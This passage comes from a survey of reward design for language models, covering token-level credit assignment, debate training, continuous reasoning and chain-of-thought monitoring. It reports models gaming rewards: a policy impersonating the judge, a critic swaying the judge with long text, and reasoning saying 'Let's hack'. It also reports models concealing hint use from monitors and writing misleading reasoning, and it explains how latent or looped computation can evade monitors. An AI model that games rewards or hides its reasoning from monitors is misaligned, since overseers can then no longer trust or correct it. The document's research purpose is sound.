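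Their proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. Their guarantee about improbable responses also weakens in long runs, because it covers only responses whose initial probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. For reward models, they developed accuracy measures that account for how much each ranking error harms training. These measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

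### Supervising steps instead of answers

One score for a whole response cannot distinguish sound reasoning from mistakes that happen to produce the right answer. A verifier gives full marks to a solution with two errors that cancel out, and policy training reinforces both errors. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions that a right-or-wrong reward would accept.

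A policy gradient can use a reward at any token, so developers can supervise each step of a solution even though text is discrete. The difficulty is getting enough judgements. If a model writes 16 solutions of 20 steps each to a problem, judging every step takes 320 judgements, while one stored answer is enough to check all 16 final results. Developers can't reuse step labels in the same way, because each new solution contains different steps.

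Process reward models learn to score steps from labelled examples. But Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, point out that these models are hard to extend to open-ended tasks because they need correct step labels for training. Human preferences have a related limitation. Chaudhari and colleagues note that people usually rate complete responses and are unlikely to give feedback on unfinished sentences.

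#### Grad2Reward

Grad2Reward obtains a reward for each token without step labels, by using the gradient of a language model that acts as the judge. The judge reads a response and a criterion and answers "True" or "False". When the answer is "True", the program computes how the log-probability of that verdict would change with the embedding $e_t$ of each token in the response. It multiplies this gradient by the embedding to get an importance score, and uses a softmax to turn the scores into shares of the reward:

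$$b_t = e_t^\top \nabla_{e_t} \log p_{\text{judge}}(\text{verdict}), \qquad r_t = r \cdot \frac{e^{b_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{b_k/\tau}}$$

With a reward of 1, a temperature $\tau$ of 1 and importance scores of 2, 1 and 0, three tokens would receive shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For each token, the program adds up the shares from that token to the end of the response and uses the totals in a token-level version of GRPO.

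The policy still learns by policy gradient, and the judge's gradient is used only to divide the reward. The method requires access to the judge's internal computation, so it cannot use a judge that is available only through a text interface.

The judge was a frozen copy of the initial model, so the method didn't need a stronger supervisor, though a larger model graded the final tests. On ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 68.9 with Grad2Reward, 65.9 with ordinary GRPO and 67.0 with RuscaRL, which uses rubrics to guide exploration. These gains suggest that dividing credit among tokens is useful, but they don't show that it identifies good reasoning. The importance scores measure which tokens influenced the judge, and a persuasive false statement can influence it too. The program also divides credit only for criteria the judge marks as met, so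 no token is blamed when a response fails a criterion.

### Training models to debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models to argue against each other before a judge. They hoped that a judge who could not assess an answer unaided could do so after an opponent had pointed out its flaws. A policy gradient suits this proposal because it needs only the result of the debate to raise the probability of the winner's arguments and lower that of the loser's. It does not need a gradient through the judge or the opponent's text.

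*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that earlier attempts to train debaters had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. Its own debaters learned by DPO from debates in which each defended one of two possible answers to a reading-comprehension question.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on competition-style mathematics. The model, of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a solution as "Alice" and criticised it as "Bob". A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. For each problem, the program picked one player's turn at random, sampled several versions of it and updated the model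 only on those, treating the earlier turns as fixed context.

The researchers measured accuracy against the correct answers, which the judge never saw. When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy eventually fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text impersonating the judge or Bob. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when a verifier supplied the reward.

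The difference in peak accuracy is small. Kenton and colleagues pooled three runs without debate and four with it, and they acknowledge that treating related samples as independent makes their statistics overstate the certainty. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice, since developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

However, Bob could win debates without being right. Without a word limit, he learned to win almost every debate by writing long critiques that swayed the judge. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also left less room to explain a subtle error. Bob's original instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode them because objecting earned him more reward. When the researchers instead rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly, although he could learn to tell right from wrong answers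 himself.

Kenton and colleagues also had the judge choose between two solutions instead of judging one. Alice learned to exploit this ranking even faster, so changing the form of the verdict did not prevent the exploitation by itself.

Experiments without training suggest when a critic is useful. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems. A critic improved the judge's classification score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them. In the successful pairs, the judge also accepted fewer wrong answers. This is especially valuable in training, where accepting a wrong answer rewards a bad response.

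Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals when labelling answers. But in Kenton and colleagues' training runs, a rebuttal by Alice helped when they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. Both results can be right, because training gives a critic time to develop misleading arguments that a rebuttal can answer.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports less encouraging results for prover–estimator games, a form of debate in which one model breaks a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no useful information. Even if a game rewards honesty at its theoretical equilibrium, gradient-based training may never reach that equilibrium.

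Debate also takes more compute per score than a single judge. Kenton and colleagues had to generate critiques as well as solutions, devote about half of each batch to training Bob, and cut the learning rate to a quarter of its previous value for stability. Debate is still appealing because it aims to get a better judgement from an overseer that already uses little enough compute to be practical.

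### What might have happened with differentiable text

The most direct objection to the argument is that human judgement is not differentiable either. Even if language models had produced continuous outputs, developers would still have needed reward models to supply a gradient, as they did for images. They therefore probably moved from human raters to reward models more because human judgement is slow and expensive than because tokens are discrete.

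A method that used the scorer's gradient would have made developers more dependent on reward models, because it needs a differentiable scorer. Discrete text pushed developers towards methods that work with any score, however it is produced, and so may have widened the choice of overseers. This too is an inference, but evidence from image generation fits it. Direct-gradient methods for images train mostly on neural preference models, while Flow-GRPO could use GenEval's object-counting rules.

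Existing software and habits helped PPO spread, and they also partly explain the choice of overseer. Bai and colleagues kept the settings of their previous reinforcement learning runs and changed mainly the source of the harmlessness labels. Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO on a single machine with eight GPUs and put their rubric judge where a verifier would otherwise go. An overseer that returns a number can be added to such a system without changing the rest of the code. That convenience would have favoured score-based overseers even if a workable gradient through text had appeared later.

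## Reasoning in words or in vectors: what overseers can read

The overseers described so far mostly judge finished responses. Reasoning models also write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the answer, which an overseer can read too. The model samples these steps as ordinary tokens, one at a time, so the same discrete sampling that blocks a reward's gradient also produces a record in words.

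Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which send each token up through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what the layers below it computed for this token and earlier ones, but results from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only through the sampled token, which becomes the next input. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought at some point. A token sampled from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, far less than the 65,536 bits that a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold.

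### Replacing the words with vectors

Continuous reasoning skips sampling and passes a vector from one reasoning step to the next, which can carry more information than a single token. Coconut (2024) feeds the network's last hidden vector back in as the next input. Soft thinking (2025) feeds back the average of the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If the one-word policy did this for a reasoning step, the next input would be a mix of 20% of the "yes" embedding and 80% of the "no" embedding. In both methods, the model returns to ordinary tokens for its answer.

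*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a model reasons in vectors instead of sampled tokens, its chain of thought is a deterministic and differentiable function of the prompt. If the training data contain the correct answer, the loss on that answer can send a gradient back through every reasoning step. One vector may also represent several lines of thought at once. The paper cites a proof that a two-layer transformer reasoning in vectors can take about $n$ steps to work out which points of an $n$-point graph are reachable, compared with $n^2$ steps with discrete tokens.

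Training such models has been difficult, however. Backpropagating through every step takes so much computation and memory that Coconut used only six continuous steps, whereas reasoning models often write thousands of tokens. Coconut also had to start from written reasoning, which it replaced with vectors in stages. A later method, CODI, trained a model to imitate one that reasons in words. Reinforcement learning would remove the need for such examples, but it has to compare different attempts, and a deterministic chain of thought is the same on every attempt.

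### Adding noise and going back to REINFORCE

Butt and colleagues solved the last problem as Flow-GRPO did for images, by deliberately adding randomness. At each step, the model receives $\tilde h_t = h_t + \sigma \epsilon_t$, the averaged embedding plus normally distributed noise, so the log-probability has the same form as in Flow-GRPO. They then applied leave-one-out REINFORCE with 32 attempts per problem. The program stores the noisy vectors and treats them as fixed data, so it never backpropagates from one reasoning step into the previous one. This allowed up to 512 continuous steps with almost no extra computation.

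The experiments compared ordinary discrete training with two continuous versions. "Soft" training blends the likely tokens, while "fuzzy" training uses a temperature so low that each input is nearly the embedding of a single token, plus noise. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 for two Llama models, one trained on a similar dataset and the other on easier school problems from GSM8K.

| Model and training data | Training | One greedy attempt | At least one success in 32 |
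|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, MATH | None | 38.0% | 82.0% |
| | Discrete | 49.1% | 78.7% |
| | Fuzzy | 48.5% | 81.5% |
| | Soft | 44.5% | 82.2% |
| 8 billion parameters, GSM8K | None | 44.4% | 79.8% |
| | Discrete | 20.2% | 45.4% |
| | Fuzzy | 44.6% | 83.1% |
| | Soft | 44.7% | 83.9% |

All these scores come from models that wrote ordinary discrete tokens during the test. Discrete tokens generally gave the best results however the model was trained, so a developer could train with vectors and still deploy a model that reasons in words.

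Butt and colleagues interpret the scores over 32 attempts as a sign of greater diversity. For the smaller model, it would be more accurate to say that continuous training preserved existing diversity, since the untrained model already solved 82.0%. For the larger model, the main benefit was avoiding the damage that discrete training did. Neither result shows that the model had learned to reason in ways words cannot express.

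### SofT-GRPO

Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SofT-GRPO*, argue that noise should be added to the token probabilities, because a vocabulary has far more tokens than an embedding has dimensions, and so one cannot trace noise in an embedding back to the probabilities that should be credited for a good result. SofT-GRPO adds Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities of up to five likely tokens and blends those tokens with Gumbel-Softmax. GRPO then works as usual, except that it uses the probability density of the noisy values in place of a token's probability. Gumbel-Softmax supplies only the randomness, and no reward gradient passes through it.

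The next table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks. The figures for one attempt are averages over 32 runs.

| Model size | GRPO, one attempt | SofT-GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, 32 attempts | SofT-GRPO, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 61.3 | 61.4 | 82.4 | 85.2 |
| 3 billion | 32.6 | 32.8 | 55.3 | 57.1 |
| 7 billion | 73.7 | 73.7 | 88.1 | 90.2 |

The average gain is a negligible 0.13 points with one attempt and 2.19 points with 32. The second figure is less reliable than it appears because some benchmarks are very small. For the smallest model, solving four more competition problems accounts for about 90% of the gain.

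On MATH-500, Zheng and colleagues report 47.2% for their 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 41.3% for Butt and colleagues' earlier method. But the lower figure is for continuous reasoning at test time, and Butt and colleagues' soft-trained model reached 44.7% with discrete tokens after training on the same data.

SofT-GRPO was also fragile. Training collapsed when Zheng and colleagues raised the Gumbel-Softmax temperature from 0.1 to 0.25, or stopped excluding the least likely tokens. They suspect the blends had moved too far from the embeddings used in pretraining. At a temperature of 0.1, most blends are close to a single token, so the version that trained well stayed near the discrete vocabulary, as fuzzy training did.

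Both methods made the reasoning continuous, so differentiating through it was possible in principle. They still used a score-function estimator because the length of the chain made differentiation impractical.

### The case for reading the reasoning

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious, so that developers can block the action or investigate. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why this can work. Some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing down its steps, and models often write down their steps on easier tasks too. The first reason gives much stronger protection, because a model that needs to write down its steps can't stop doing so and still succeed.

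Reasoning can also reveal what an answer does not. If training rewards only the answer, it does not directly discourage a model from writing in its reasoning that it plans to cheat. Models caught exploiting flaws in their tests have written phrases such as "Let's hack".

Monitoring is reliable only if models keep reasoning in language that people understand and the most dangerous behaviour requires extended reasoning. Korbak and colleagues consider both conditions uncertain. More reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the text drift from ordinary English. Rewarding reasoning for looking good could make it less faithful. Rewarding answers for looking good can also change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. New architectures could let models reason at length in vectors.

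They recommend that developers measure how well monitors work on each model, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train or release. They do not want an absolute rule, because supervising the reasoning might sometimes improve a model's behaviour enough to justify a small loss of legibility.

Policy gradients make that kind of supervision easy, because a developer can add a monitor's verdict to the reward. The model may then learn to avoid the words that trigger the monitor without changing its behaviour.

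### What a monitor can recover from vectors

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested how much worse a monitor performs without written reasoning. It used versions of Llama-3.2-1B that reasoned either in text or in vectors. Each question came with a hint in which the user guessed the correct answer. The model counted as relying on the hint if it gave that answer with the hint and a different one without it. The monitor had to detect this reliance from the hinted run alone.

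Not all the models relied on hints naturally, so the researchers fine-tuned them to do so. They measured each monitor by the probability that it scores a random case where the model relied on a hint higher than a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The table shows average scores on test questions from the training datasets and on questions from new datasets.

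| Reasoning | What the monitor reads | Maths | Maths, new dataset | General questions | General questions, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Text | Internal activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Vectors (CODI) | Answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Vectors (CODI) | Vectors translated into tokens, and answer | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
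| Vectors (CODI) | Internal activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

In mathematics, written reasoning helped show when the model had relied on the hint, because its final answer then often contradicted its last calculation. This happened in 79% of the cases where the model had relied on the hint and in 4% of the others. On general questions, the model could write a plausible argument for the hinted answer, and a comparable mismatch appeared in only 26% of the cases where it had relied on the hint. On these questions, reading the reasoning gave no advantage over seeing only the answers of the model that reasoned in vectors.

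Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals matter more than whether the reasoning is in words. Their results support this, but the comparison leaves out an important advantage of text. Every monitor in the table learned from labelled examples of the behaviour it was looking for. A general-purpose language model with no such training scored 0.88 in mathematics by reading the written reasoning. There was no equivalent test for vectors, whose translations on general questions were mostly unreadable. Developers who do not know in advance what kind of misbehaviour to look for have no labelled examples of it, so a monitor that can read the reasoning without such training is much more useful to them. The study also covers only one small model and one kind of misbehaviour.

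### More computation between words

Looped models still write out a chain of thought, but they do more computation between tokens by passing the hidden vectors through the same layers several times. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) varied the number of loops in Ouro, a family of small reasoning models that normally uses four. In five of their eight tasks, the question included the correct answer as the user's guess, and in the other three it included a condition the model should consider. A monitor checked whether the reasoning acknowledged using this information.

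When researchers told the 1.4-billion-parameter model to conceal its use of the guess, its monitorability score on logic problems fell from 77.9% with four loops to 41.8% with eight. The score also fell from 40.8% to 23.6% in science and from 54.4% to 43.6% in engineering. In one logic problem, the reasoning referred to the guess 22 times with four loops, 6 times with six and never with eight. Scores on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable. Neither shorter reasoning nor lower accuracy explained the declines.

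This is the cleanest evidence that hidden computation can reduce what a monitor can detect, because only the number of loops changed. But eight loops is twice Ouro's default, and the logic test had only 50 questions. Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. Its average score under instructions to conceal was 78.8%, near the top of the ordinary models' range of 66.2% to 79.3%. Running the layers twice therefore does not by itself make a model hard to monitor.

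The question became urgent when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, reports that OpenAI used looping in part of the model but said it had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Critics worried mainly about the precedent. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online essay, says that competition could push developers to increase the number of loops.

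OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was substantially less monitorable than earlier models. Most of the gap came from shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. OpenAI gave its models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%.

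OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the increase in control, which grew during reinforcement learning and accompanied a greater ability to work without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tested that ability on competition mathematics. Without any chain of thought, Astra could solve half of the problems rated at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that making a model larger also lets it do more computation before each token. Astra's results therefore show a decline in monitorability but cannot isolate the effect of looping.

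One proposed safeguard is for companies to report how much serial computation a model can do without writing anything down. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* describes a way to measure this. Counting loops per token may not be enough, because some designs let early loops on a new token use the results of late loops on previous tokens, according to *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*. Information can then return to earlier loops without being written out as a word.

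### Does the discrete draw keep reasoning legible?

The best evidence that it does comes from tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve mathematics problems that normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens while it worked on software. Astra solved some of them, but it could not disguise the necessary steps as text about something else, and a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions detected the secret work every time.

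Sampling forces long reasoning through tokens, but those tokens need not mean what people think they mean. Korbak and colleagues note that a model could in principle give tokens private meanings, and they say models mostly use words as people do because they are pretrained on human text.

Readable text can also be mostly unrelated to how the model computes its answer. When OpenAI told Astra not to think about a trivia question in its reasoning, the model described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The tokens were discrete and the English was clear, but a monitor would have learned nothing about how the model found the answer.

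OpenAI has tried to preserve the chain of thought as a record of a model's reasoning by not rewarding or penalising its content. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) writes that the company hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model from users mainly to keep it free of such pressure. But he expects to rely on it less, because models now mix reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without words.

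The gradient problem probably explains little of why developers still use written reasoning. REINFORCE can also train continuous reasoning, as both soft-token methods show, so developers could abandon words without solving the problem of differentiating through text. A more likely explanation is that pretrained models already know how to reason in words, while reasoning in vectors has so far brought only small gains in accuracy. Latent reasoning reduces the number of steps a model needs, though, and looping can save computation. If those savings grow, legibility will depend on how much of them developers are willing to give up to keep reasoning in words.
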